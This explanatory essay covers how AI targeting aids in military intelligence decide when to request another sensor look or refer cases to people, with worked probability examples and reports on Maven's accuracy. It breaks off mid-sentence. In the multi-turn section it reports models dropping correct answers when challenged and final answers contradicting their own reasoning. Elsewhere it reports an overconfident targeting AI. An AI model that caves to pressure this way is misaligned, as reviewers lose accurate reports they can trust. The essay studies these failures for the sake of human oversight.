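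The choice of sensor and platform depends on what needs to be observed. An ordinary camera can show paint on a playground but cannot see through cloud, while radar works through cloud and at night but does not show the paint. A satellite passes over quickly, while a drone can watch a gate all morning. Software can also choose the wrong sensor. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a general's description of AI-written plans with a sensor unsuited to the weather.

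Then the operator waits, usually while doing something else. In two recent experiments, reported in *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) and *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), participants guarding a simulated convoy had to break off to solve map problems, then return to a decision about the convoy. An operator interrupted like this needs a note of what the image was for. Without one, the image arrives as one more item in the queue, and the operator may forget the question it was meant to answer.

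Finally, the operator updates the estimate by as much as the new evidence warrants, and corrects the record so that the next person does not start from the old label.

### Who may send a sensor where

A unit may redirect its own drone, but an operator can rarely get a satellite pointed at a building just by asking, because the national agency that runs it has many customers. A collection manager handles requests between the people who need information and the crews who operate the sensors. Mitchell Forum (2024), an air-power paper series, gives the order of work as prioritising the requirements, identifying suitable assets, and then tasking them.

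There are usually more places of interest than collectors, so managers have to ration collection. *Intellection* (Frame, Morgan and colleagues, 2020) turns this problem into a board game for training Air Force intelligence staff. Eight players control reconnaissance aircraft, including four Reaper drones and a U-2, and have ten minutes to plan routes over spaces worth between 20 and 100 points. A ninth player, the senior intelligence duty officer, sees new requirements hidden from the others and can order an aircraft off its route to meet them. The other players can argue, but the officer makes the final decision. To win, the team must cover every space worth 60 points or more and meet at least 15 of the new requirements, two goals that conflict.

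A class of eight students with collection experience played an early version that had no duty officer. They covered about 85% of the targets on the board and met two of the four requirements that came up during play. The four Reaper players coordinated closely, while the other four mostly planned alone.

When an operator doubts whether a building is a school, the doubt enters this system as a new requirement, and meeting it takes sensor time away from something else. Whether the request gets that time depends heavily on the points table. If the headquarters gives points for finding enemy equipment and none for ruling out a mistake, the request will tend to lose, even though nobody has decided that the possible school does not matter.

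MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, points to another obstacle. Staffs manage tasking separately for each type of intelligence and organise it around fixed areas. MITRE is concerned with mobile targets, which move out of those areas, and wants managers to organise collection around objects instead. The separation by type also matters for buildings. A local source or a public website may be the quickest way to find out whether a building is a school, but the person handling imagery requests may have no way to ask for either.

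### When another look is worth its cost

In decision theory, another look is worth taking when it is expected to reduce the loss from error by more than the combined loss from delay and from using the sensor's time. Applying this rule requires knowing how much a new image could change the estimate.

Suppose the old record gives odds of 9:1 that the building is military, or 90%. A fresh image shows features that are 20 times likelier if the building is a school. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the new evidence:

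9 × 1/20 = 0.45

The odds are now 0.45:1, so the probability that the "military" label is correct is 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or about 31%. The label was fairly confident before this one picture, but now it is probably wrong.

Suppose instead that the operator looks at the old image again and sees the same storehouse. The odds stay at 9:1 because they already account for that image. A more careful reader might notice something the first one missed, but the image can't show a playground built after the satellite passed.

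The operator has to request the fresh image before knowing what it will show. Suppose 80% of images of a working school would show the features, compared with 4% of images of a military building, which may have its own sports court (again a ratio of 20). The chance of seeing the features is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 11.6%. If they do not appear, the probability that the building is military rises from 90% to about 98%.

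Suppose that leaving the label "military" on a school does roughly 100 units of harm, and removing it from a military building does roughly 20.

| | Expected cost of error |
|---|---|
| Keep the label without looking | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Remove the label without looking | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Look, and remove the label only if the features appear | (0.1 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.9 × 0.04 × 20) = 2.72 |

Without a fresh image, keeping the label has the lower expected loss, at 10. With the image, the expected loss falls to 2.72. The image is therefore worth requesting unless the delay and the sensor's time together add more than 7.28 units of loss. This is true even though the image will most likely confirm the label.

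Under the same rule, another look has no value if it could not change the decision. With these penalties for error, staff should keep the label as long as the odds of a depot are above 5:1. Suppose the operator requests another image to check for trucks, which appear in 60% of images of depots and 50% of images of schools. Seeing a truck would raise the odds to 10.8:1, and seeing none would lower them to 7.2:1. Both are above 5:1, so the label would stay however sharp the image was.

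The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on judgements about how much harm each outcome would do. A headquarters in a hurry can rate the harm from delay so high that the test always rules out a second look. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people object to them.

The rule is also only a way to allocate sensors, and it does not make an attack lawful at 90% or any other figure. Additional Protocol I requires a staff to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not serving a military purpose, and the duty to verify targets applies regardless of the staff's calculations. If another look would take too many resources, the staff can still choose not to attack the building.

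Military researchers also use "value of information" in a different sense. *Using the Value of Information (VoI) Metric to Improve Sensemaking* (2018) reports a US Army Research Laboratory experiment that showed 303 online participants a diagram of linked points and asked them to pick the one they "know most about". That question is about information people already have, whereas an operator choosing where to send a sensor needs to know what the next observation would add.

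### Software that recommends the next look

Collection managers have long used one sensor to direct another, which they call "tip and cue". For example, a radar picks up a ship and a camera then photographs it. AI extends this practice from fixed rules to requests in ordinary language. *Cognitive tip and cue* (Cerezo Falco, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework that reads a free-text request and recommends sensors based on how similar requests performed in the past. The paper reports that the framework's plans respect the practical constraints on collection and choose data providers that match "tradecraft intuition". This shows that the software can imitate experienced managers, but not whether its choices resolve more doubts than theirs.

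Other projects are at an earlier stage, or only their developers have described them. Charles River Analytics, which has US Army funding for a collection planner called AFICIONADO, argues that managers who rely on personal experience leave gaps and duplicate each other's work. Riverside Research's *Dynamic Intelligence and Orchestration* describes a prototype in which AI agents arrange collection in response to plain-language queries. Field tests support one older project, although its developers ran the tests themselves. *Automated Decision Support for Collaborative, Interactive Classification* reports on an urban reconnaissance system funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The developers tested it for more than three years, in simulation and outdoors with role-players, and found that it helped with data collection and made the people and software together more accurate at classification.

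Some software recommends a look and leaves the choice to the manager, while other software sends the sensor automatically. There is a good case for letting software order some looks by itself, since a wasted photograph does far less harm than a mistaken strike. But if a model automatically requests a second look at each of forty marked vehicles, an operator's single question about a school must compete for sensor time with forty requests that no person chose. A manager can correct this only if the system shows which requests came from people and what each request was meant to settle.

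### Experiments on collection aids

*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) tested how well people catch bad recommendations about where to send a collector, using truck deliveries as a stand-in task. The researchers asked 247 people, recruited online, to send trucks to the most valuable delivery regions. Each participant checked four plans from simulated software advisers and could change them. The plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible score, and the researchers made the flaws plausible but detectable by a careful novice.

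Participants partly noticed the difference and trusted the 40% adviser less than the perfect one, but they still performed significantly worse with every flawed adviser than with the perfect one. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which people start from the plan in front of them and stay too close to it, even when they distrust it.

Some drop in scores with the flawed plans was almost inevitable, because anyone who simply accepted a perfect plan got a perfect score. No group worked without an adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether a flawed adviser is worse than none. The effect was also small. The adviser's accuracy explained between 3% and 4% of the variation in scores on the first two maps and had no reliable effect on the last two. People who called themselves familiar with algorithms trusted the advisers more and scored lower, which should worry a headquarters that relies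 on its experts.

Real collection planning is harder than the 2022 task. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance*, a study in which participants chose between route plans for two trucks, lists reasons including scattered locations, limits on when a sensor can collect, and new requirements that arrive during an operation. The 2022 participants worked at their own pace on maps that did not change.

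Aids that help people to frame the question have had mixed results. Nelson tested Sphinx on 40 active-duty service members, who read a short mystery story with four hidden clues. The two groups using Sphinx found 68% and 75% of the clues, against 28% and 33% in the two groups without it. Part of this gap may reflect what people recorded, because Sphinx required its users to write the clues down, while the others only had to justify an answer. Sphinx users did not solve the mystery significantly more often, and even in the best group only six of ten people got it right. An earlier experiment by Nelson, Maresca and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) as a Support System*, also found that a method for defining the question helped people to find clues, and that it helped more with repetition. It seems easier to help people find the relevant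 facts than to help them draw the right conclusion.

Nelson, Morgan and colleagues (2025, *Does Military Experience Influence Intel Collection Efficacy When Providing Chatter Locations*) found that military and non-military players ended up performing similarly in an Air Force game about when and why to collect imagery. This is only modest support for applying the results of the studies that used novices to professionals, because a game leaves out much of what experience teaches.

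None of these aids helps an operator who feels no doubt. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats using software that pointed out possible ones. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An operator in that state sees little reason to request another look, and many people in a wartime headquarters are tired.

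### How a fresh look can mislead

If an operator uses all the sensor time to check objects that a model has marked, the checks remove some false labels but cannot find a clinic that the model never recognised. To the operator, the model's record appears to improve because nobody counts what it missed. A planner that learns from past requests may make this worse by sending sensors where earlier ones found something. Reserving some sensor time for places the model left unmarked, including a few chosen at random, can partly remedy this.

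Searching for confirmation is a more familiar mistake. An operator who believes that a building is a depot asks a drone to watch for trucks, sees trucks, and grows more certain. But in the example above, seeing trucks barely helped to distinguish a depot from a school, so five more pictures of them would add little, especially if they showed the same truck. Asking the drone to look for evidence that would rule out a depot would take no more sensor time.

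Absence of evidence is harder to judge, because it sometimes counts as evidence. Suppose that 30% of daytime images of a working school show children outdoors, against 1% of images of a depot. Seeing children multiplies the odds of a school by 30, while seeing an empty yard multiplies the odds of a depot by only about 1.4, from 9:1 to 12.7:1. At night or during the holidays, an empty yard is almost no evidence either way. A brief that states "no civilians observed" without giving the time of the image therefore omits what the approver most needs to know. The 2026 strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, also raises the important question of what a current image would have shown.

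An adversary can also cause a sensor to find nothing. Nelson et al. (2024) warn that deception and jamming may keep critical information out of what sensors collect. So before drawing any conclusion from a sensor finding nothing, an analyst has to ask whether it could have detected the object if it had been there.

Adding sensors helps only if they can fail independently. Three independent reports that each triple the odds multiply them by 27, but if the second and third merely repeat the first, the odds should only triple. Two cameras looking down at the same roof are somewhere in between, since neither can see a classroom under it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the 1999 NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade among the mistakes that happened despite large staffs and rigorous processes. The databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its former address,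 so checking one against another could not reveal it. This is a strong reason to record where each report came from, because an approver who sees three sources in a brief has to know whether they all go back to one.

### Constant surveillance and its price

A defender of current practice might reply that rationing is no longer necessary, because when drones and satellites watch an area continuously, the operator can check every doubt with almost no extra sensor time. This argument has considerable merit. Under the value-of-information rule, more looks are worth taking when sensor time is less scarce. Continuous coverage also helps with the empty yard, because three weeks of morning footage would show whether children arrive, while a single image could easily miss them.

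But someone still has to look at what the sensors collect. In 2013 the Air Force Research Laboratory was already studying the difficulties units had in using persistent wide-area imagery, which films a large area at once, for real-time missions. Software has since taken over much of the search, as in Maven, but human attention is still scarce, and researchers now build that limit into their experiments. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, participants monitored a classifier's calls on troop movements from nine simulated satellites. They could review only two at a time, and the panel refreshed every 30 seconds. Continuous overhead video also still misses whatever is hidden from above.

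The stronger objection is that to record children arriving at a school every morning, a force has to record everyone else in the street, nearly all of them civilians who have not agreed to it and cannot refuse. The recordings can also be used for purposes other than protecting them. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* describes reports that Lavender, an Israeli system, used mass surveillance data on the roughly 2.3 million people of Gaza to give individuals threat scores from 1 to 100. The reported signals included membership of WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of address. Families who flee bombardment change address often, so such a system could rate them as more threatening because they fled. The Israeli military disputes the account and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

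A mistaken strike harms civilians far more than a photograph does, which justifies looking at a building before attacking it but not keeping a searchable record of a whole town. Most verification needs much less. Dated satellite images, too coarse to identify anyone, can show that a playground or a wall has appeared. If a doubt remains, a drone can watch one gate for a few mornings, and the force can delete the video once it has corrected the record. Some questions, such as who sleeps in a house, need closer and longer observation, and in those cases verification does conflict with privacy.

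## When the model should hand a case to a person

An operator can only send a sensor for another look if somebody has noticed that a case is doubtful. A model may label thousands of objects in a day, far more than people can examine carefully, so the software needs a rule for choosing which ones a person should judge. When a model hands a case to a person instead of answering it, this is called deferral.

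Sending every case to a person may not be safer, because someone who has to approve everything has little attention left for the few cases that need it. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, relays an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### The cost of asking

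The basic rule comes from research on machines that read printed text. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and referring the case to a person costs c. The model gives its likeliest label a probability p. If the model answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − p. Referral is cheaper when

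1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c.

If referring a case to a person is a tenth as bad as making an error, the model should refer every case in which its top probability is below 90%. If people are busy and a referral is three tenths as bad as an error, the threshold drops to 70%. With only two possible labels, the top probability is never below 50%, so the model should refer nothing once a referral is at least half as bad as an error.

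Chow's rule assumes the model's probability is accurate. It also has no separate term for the person's mistakes, as if the person were always right.

Research on "learning to defer" drops the second assumption. It studies systems that either answer or pass the decision to a human expert, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines the field. The rule for the team is to refer when

the model's expected loss on this case > the person's expected loss on this case + the cost of review.

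A model assigns a 55% probability to its label for a vehicle in a blurred photograph, and an analyst looking at the same photograph would be right 60% of the time. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.45 if the model decides and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 if the case is referred. Chow's rule would refer this case, but the team rule would not, because the photograph offers the analyst little more information than it offers the model, and a better photograph is needed.

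Even a fairly confident model should sometimes refer a case to a person who knows more. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a building is a warehouse, while an analyst who can read local websites would be right 99% of the time. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and the analyst's review as a loss of 0.02, the expected loss is 0.03 with referral and 0.05 without it.

To use the team rule, a headquarters has to know how often its people are wrong, and about what. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research pairs one model with one person, and developers train the rule on past cases that have both a known answer and the expert's decision. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) concludes that developers can train good deferral rules while asking experts substantially fewer questions, which would help a short-staffed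 headquarters. But the staff still needs correct answers to train the rule on, and may not find out for months whether a building was a school.

People's accuracy also changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulated experts who were not always available and whose accuracy drifted between perfect and chance level. If a rule for handing cases to an analyst is based on their accuracy in the first week of a war, it may work badly by the fifth week.

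### Unequal mistakes

So far we have treated all errors as equally harmful. In the earlier example of the possible school, though, leaving the label "military" on a civilian building did 100 units of harm, and removing it from a military building did 20. We will count each review as 2 units of harm and assume, for now, that reviewers make no mistakes.

If both errors have a loss of 20, Chow's rule applies with c = 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. The model should then refer any object whose probability of being military is between 10% and 90%.

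If the loss from calling a civilian object military rises to 100, the label "military" has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that the object is military. This is more than 2 whenever q is below 98%, so the upper threshold moves from 90% to 98%, while the lower one stays at 10%. A model that is 95% sure an object is civilian can keep the case, but it should refer the case if it is 95% sure the object is military.

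Reviewers make mistakes. If these add an average loss of 1 unit per case, the total loss per referral is 3 units, and the model should refer objects to which it assigns a probability between 15% and 97%.

A headquarters that put the harm of labelling a civilian object as military at 1,000 units would have to review every "military" label with a confidence below 99.7%. The policy is defensible, but it needs many more reviewers. Staff would also have to check thousands of cases to tell a model that is right 99.7% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time.

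### A batch of 100 objects

If no person reviews an object, the model gives it the label with the lower expected loss. Suppose the model estimates an 80% probability that an object is military, and the loss is 20 for labelling a military object civilian and 100 for labelling a civilian object military. The expected loss is 0.8 × 20 = 16 for the label "civilian" and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for "military", so the model labels the object civilian.

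| Objects | Probability of "military" | Label without review | Expected loss per object without review | Expected loss per object with review | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | Military | 1 | 3 | No |
| 20 | 95% | Military | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 10 | 80% | Civilian | 16 | 3 | Yes |
| 10 | 50% | Civilian | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| 20 | 5% | Civilian | 1 | 3 | No |

The expected loss for the batch is 420 if the model decides everything, but falls to 180 if it refers the 40 objects that the rule picks out to a person.

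But suppose the reviewers have time for only 15 of the 40. The result then depends on the order in which they take them.

| Which 15 objects people review | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Referred objects in order of arrival (on average) | 330 |
| Those nearest to 50% | 285 |
| Those where review saves most | 255 |

The best review order does not start with the cases the model is least sure of. Reviewing an object at 80% saves 13 units, but reviewing one at 50% saves only 7 because it already has the safer label, "civilian".

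Even if reviewers work in the best order, they review none of the 20 objects at 95%. All 20 keep the label "military", and on average one of them is civilian. The 40 objects at 99% also go unreviewed, however much time the reviewers have. Ten such batches would contain 400 objects at 99%, and about four of them would be civilian.

When no one has time to review a referred case, the software may let the model's label stand, so that doubtful objects are treated as military although nobody has decided that they are. If the software instead marks the case as unresolved and keeps it off the list of nominations, a shortage of reviewers slows the headquarters down. This second design protects civilians better, but a commander in a hurry will dislike it.

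Recent research builds this shortage into the rule. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a referred case joins a queue for the expert, and the learning system receives the right answer only after the expert has dealt with the case. Because of the queue, the loss from referring another case depends on how busy the expert already is. The same happens in the batch with 15 places, where each additional object pushes out another whose review would have saved 7 units, so the real loss from a referral is 10 units, not 3. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for how much work the person has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. The lower limit is useful because people who rarely judge cases are likely to get worse at it.

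### Three reasons for doubt

All of these rules start from a probability, which does not show why a case is doubtful. The view may be poor, the object may be unfamiliar, or people may not have agreed on the category.

A confidence score works best for flagging cases where the object is hard to see. If the training images included vehicles under thin cloud or half hidden by trees, the model has learned that such images could show several things, so it spreads its probability across several labels. The top probability then falls below the threshold, and the model refers the case to a person, who may need a new image more than a second opinion.

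Unfamiliar objects are especially dangerous because the model's confidence score may stay high. Many classifiers divide 100% among a fixed set of labels. If the only labels are "truck", "tank" and "rocket launcher", with no option for "none of these", the model must give a combine harvester one of those three. If the harvester's long unloading pipe looks like a launch tube, the model may give "rocket launcher" 97%. Developers can add a test of how much a new image differs from the training images, or compare several models and refer cases to a person when the models disagree. Both methods help, but models trained on the same photographs tend to have the same gaps.

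More images or better training cannot settle a dispute over what counts as a military objective. A power station, for example, may supply both a barracks and a hospital. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A model can correctly classify the building as a power station with 99% confidence, but that doesn't establish whether it meets either part of this test. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, a view many lawyers elsewhere reject. A model trained on labels from an American staff would probably reproduce the American view and assign it a high confidence score.

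Cases involving objects that always need a human judgement, such as power stations, bridges and hospitals, should go to the lawyer and the approver regardless of the model's confidence. A headquarters can arrange this by listing those kinds of object. It would also help if each referral included the reason for it, because an analyst who receives only a confidence score of 62% does not know whether to order an image, find a specialist or call the lawyer.

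### When the score is wrong

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model labels 1,000 objects as trucks with 90% confidence and about 900 of them are trucks, it is calibrated at that level. Developers test this by grouping a model's answers by confidence score and counting how many in each group are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

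Many modern models are overconfident after training. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that developers could correct much of this by rescaling the models' confidence scores using a fresh set of examples. The correction is only reliable for images like those examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse as the test data differed more from the training data.

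A model's average accuracy can also hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence every time it labels a vehicle a truck. It is right 97.5% of the time in clear weather, which accounts for four-fifths of the test images, and 60% of the time in snow, which accounts for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, so it seems perfectly calibrated. In a snowy month it will still report 90% confidence, but four in ten of its labels will be wrong. If it refers cases to a person only when its confidence is below 80%, it will refer none of these errors.

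In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting AI was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, according to Military Times, which cites remarks to Defense One by Daniel Simpson, a general. Simpson called the AI "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Under Chow's rule, the expected loss from answering at 90% confidence is 0.1, but this model's average loss was about 0.75.

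Maven has had trouble with changed terrain from the start. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed the project, said in remarks reported by IBTimes UK that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in the training videos, so his team had to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a deployment. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a reposted review of Manson's book. The review adds that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, which makes it hard to keep up with a changing battlefield.

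Users sometimes notice for themselves that a model is performing worse. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps saw an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, so it had a regular way to get such problems fixed. A change in the weather is obvious, but a staff is less likely to notice that farmers in a new region use a machine that was missing from the training images.

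The main problem with camouflage is that a model may not detect the object at all, leaving no score and no case to refer to a person. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A decoy such as an inflatable launcher, by contrast, can get a high score because its makers copied the features that a model or a person would look for.

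### How accurate is Maven?

Reports on Maven often repeat that the system identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, and human analysts 84% of the time. Military Times gives these figures in the present tense and adds that Maven's rate drops below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. It traces the data to the Pentagon through a 2024 Bloomberg report, so the figures are more than two years old.

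The retellings differ in their details. York's Kyiv Independent article, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (2024), also credits Bloomberg but applies the figures to recognising a tank, and gives 30% for snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to objects in general. It says that the results came from tests, that the human analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps, and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. None of the three gives the number of images or separates objects that the model missed from objects that it mislabelled. This distinction matters a great deal for civilians, because mislabelling a tractor as a tank endangers its driver in a way that missing a tank does not.

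Taken at face value, the figures strongly support human review. The model's expected loss is 0.40 and the analyst's is 0.16, so referring a detection is worthwhile on average if the burden of the review is less than 0.24 of an error. Review does not guarantee the right answer, though, because the analysts also got about one case in six wrong.

The earliest figures conflict even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The locations differ, and the measures may too. If 100 vehicles are in view and the model marks 80 of them, along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but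 56% of its marks are wrong. Manson's account fits this explanation. She told Hendrix that the first algorithms in Somalia picked up everything and flickered on and off, because they assessed each video frame separately, and that the analysts quickly stopped using them.

No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. The NGA says its version tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then gave a figure for speed rather than accuracy, saying that the delay in running the models had improved by 80% in a year (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). He also said the agency had accredited two models, one of them used in NGA Maven, under a new programme of standards. If the agency published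 the test results from such accreditations, they could provide the missing accuracy figures.

Until someone publishes a current test with separate results for bad conditions, a headquarters has good reason to measure its own error rate before it sets a referral threshold. Computer vision has improved since early 2024, and 60% may well understate what Maven can do today. Advocates of the technology think doubts about its reliability are out of date. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, calls computer vision mature for detecting changes against a known baseline and tracking objects over time, and argues that the remaining problem is adoption. But a model that reliably spots a new vehicle beside a building may still mistake civilian vehicles for military ones in unfamiliar terrain, and the first ability does not establish how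 often that happens.

### Handing over a case in both directions

Sometimes the person should hand the work to the model. A person who has watched one gate for three hours is likely to miss things, while software searches every frame the same way. Kraus writes that during a live raid early in Maven, an algorithm found someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

The operator usually knows more than the model receives. Suppose an operator is watching a gate because a local source has reported that the building is now a clinic. If the operator sets the software to send an alert when a vehicle arrives, but doesn't include the reason, an ambulance and an ammunition truck will produce the same alert. The operator has to specify what would count as evidence of a clinic, and write down the source's report for whoever receives the alert.

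When the model hands over a case, the operator may have been working on something else for hours. People who have left a task to a machine lose track of the situation and take over badly, which automation researchers call the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had relied on an automated aid for navigation decisions were slower to decide after it failed than people who had worked without it. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the easy work leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice for them. A deferral rule has this effect because it is designed to send the operator only the hard cases.

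A person may also be handed a case they have not been following. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria, while most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

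The label "vehicle" was correct, and setting any confidence threshold would not have revealed the problem. The commander had to judge who was inside. People had missed the vehicle until then, so probably nobody had seen where it came from.

Referral is also less worthwhile when reviewers know nothing of a case's history. In the batch of 100 objects, reviewers' mistakes caused an average loss of 1 unit per case. If reviewers without the history made mistakes that caused an average loss of 6 units, the total loss from referral would be 8 units per case. Letting the model decide the 20 objects at 95% would lose only 5 units per case, so they would no longer be worth referring, even with unlimited reviewers. A short record of the case's history can therefore matter as much as an additional reviewer. It should include the time of each image, the earlier reports on the place, the model's second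 most likely label and the reason for the referral. The reviewer may still need to question the model or the analyst, which takes more than one exchange.

The display can also hide evidence. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's early users had to choose whether to mark a person with a box, which left the person visible, or a blob, which could cover whatever was on the person's shoulder. If the blob hides whether a man is carrying a weapon or a spade, the reviewer can't correct the label.

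*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied what reviewers want from such a display. In four workshops, people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they learned where the AI tended to go wrong or when they concentrated on borderline cases. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, and be able to consult colleagues. Grading tests is very different from military work, and the workshops are better evidence of what reviewers find helpful than of how many errors they catch.

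Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. The person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and be motivated to do the job properly. A deferral rule that sends a case to an exhausted analyst with no background on it fails to meet the second and third conditions.

Reviewers who concentrate on borderline cases can miss confident errors, such as a harvester that the model labels "launcher" at 97%. A headquarters can look for such errors by also sending reviewers a few confident cases picked at random. If each batch has 40 objects scored at 99% and reviewers check two of them, they will have checked 100 after fifty batches. A calibrated model would get about one of those 100 wrong. If the reviewers find ten errors, the staff should stop relying on the scores until the developers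 have corrected them.

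## Refining a judgement over several exchanges

An analyst who receives a doubtful case can question the model about it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports Palantir's claim that users of MetaConstellation, its platform for combining data from satellites and other sensors, can ask in plain English for clarification of the system's outputs. The exchange can correct a wrong label, but it can also make the analyst more certain that the wrong label is right.

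### One case in five turns

Suppose a database lists the building beside the truck as a military store. Before reading the entry, the operator thought the building was as likely to be civilian as military. Such entries are four times as common for military buildings as for civilian ones, so the odds that the building is military are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

In the first turn, the model proposes the label "military store" with a probability of 80%. The log should record the label, the probability, the model version, and every source the model used, with its date. Here the only source is a three-year-old entry.

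In the second turn, the operator challenges the label or adds a fact. Here, the operator adds that a local source saw patients going into the building last week. The log must record the source, the date and how the source knew. It must also separate facts from opinions, because "the operator doubts this" can easily become "reporting casts doubt on this" in a later summary.

In the third turn, the model revises its estimate. If such a report is six times as likely for a clinic as for a store, the odds of a store fall from 4:1 to 4 × 1/6 = 0.67:1, a probability of 40%. The log should include the new probability and the item that caused the change. If no item explains the change, the model may have revised its estimate only because the operator disagreed with it.

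The log should also keep the model's written reasoning, because someone who sees only the answers would miss any contradiction between the two. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models through eight turns of pressure. In the models that reasoned well, the most common failure was that the reasoning stayed correct to the end while the final answer changed to a wrong one.

In the fourth turn, the operator asks what would change the model's answer. The model might reply that a morning queue at the door would suggest a clinic, that a loading ramp would suggest a store, and that its estimate depends on the entry still being current. The operator records the reply before ordering an image.

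In the fifth turn, the operator closes the case or leaves it open. The log should record who decided, the final probability and any remaining doubt. If the case stays open, the log should also include the observation still needed and a review date. With the probability at 40% and a drone available, this operator leaves the case open.

### What another turn can add

The local source's report was new evidence, and it halved the probability. Exposing an assumption can change it as much, without any new observation of the building. If the operator learns that entries as old as this one are only twice as common for military buildings as for others, the odds fall to 2 × 1/6 = 0.33:1, or 25%.

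A rival hypothesis can also help. "Store or clinic" leaves out the possibility that the building has a clinic at the front and a store at the back. That would explain both the entry and the patients, and would change what the lawyer and the approver have to decide.

However, the model may not supply the missing hypothesis. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a US Army War College exercise in July 2025 in which students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left out Taiwan, and their AI tool never mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, which is a lot to infer from one exercise with a 2025 system. Still, it would be unwise to count on the model to raise a possibility that is missing from both the operator's questions and the documents.

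Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no new evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that this kind of challenge made models abandon correct answers, and that neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrected wrong ones. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models reversed about 46% of their answers after this question, and that their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Those models are now old, but the newer result is similar. An operator learns more by asking for the source and its date.

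### Counting one source twice

Suppose that, before the local source's report arrives, the operator reads the database entry and agrees with the model. Two judgements now favour "military", each at 4:1. Treating them as independent gives

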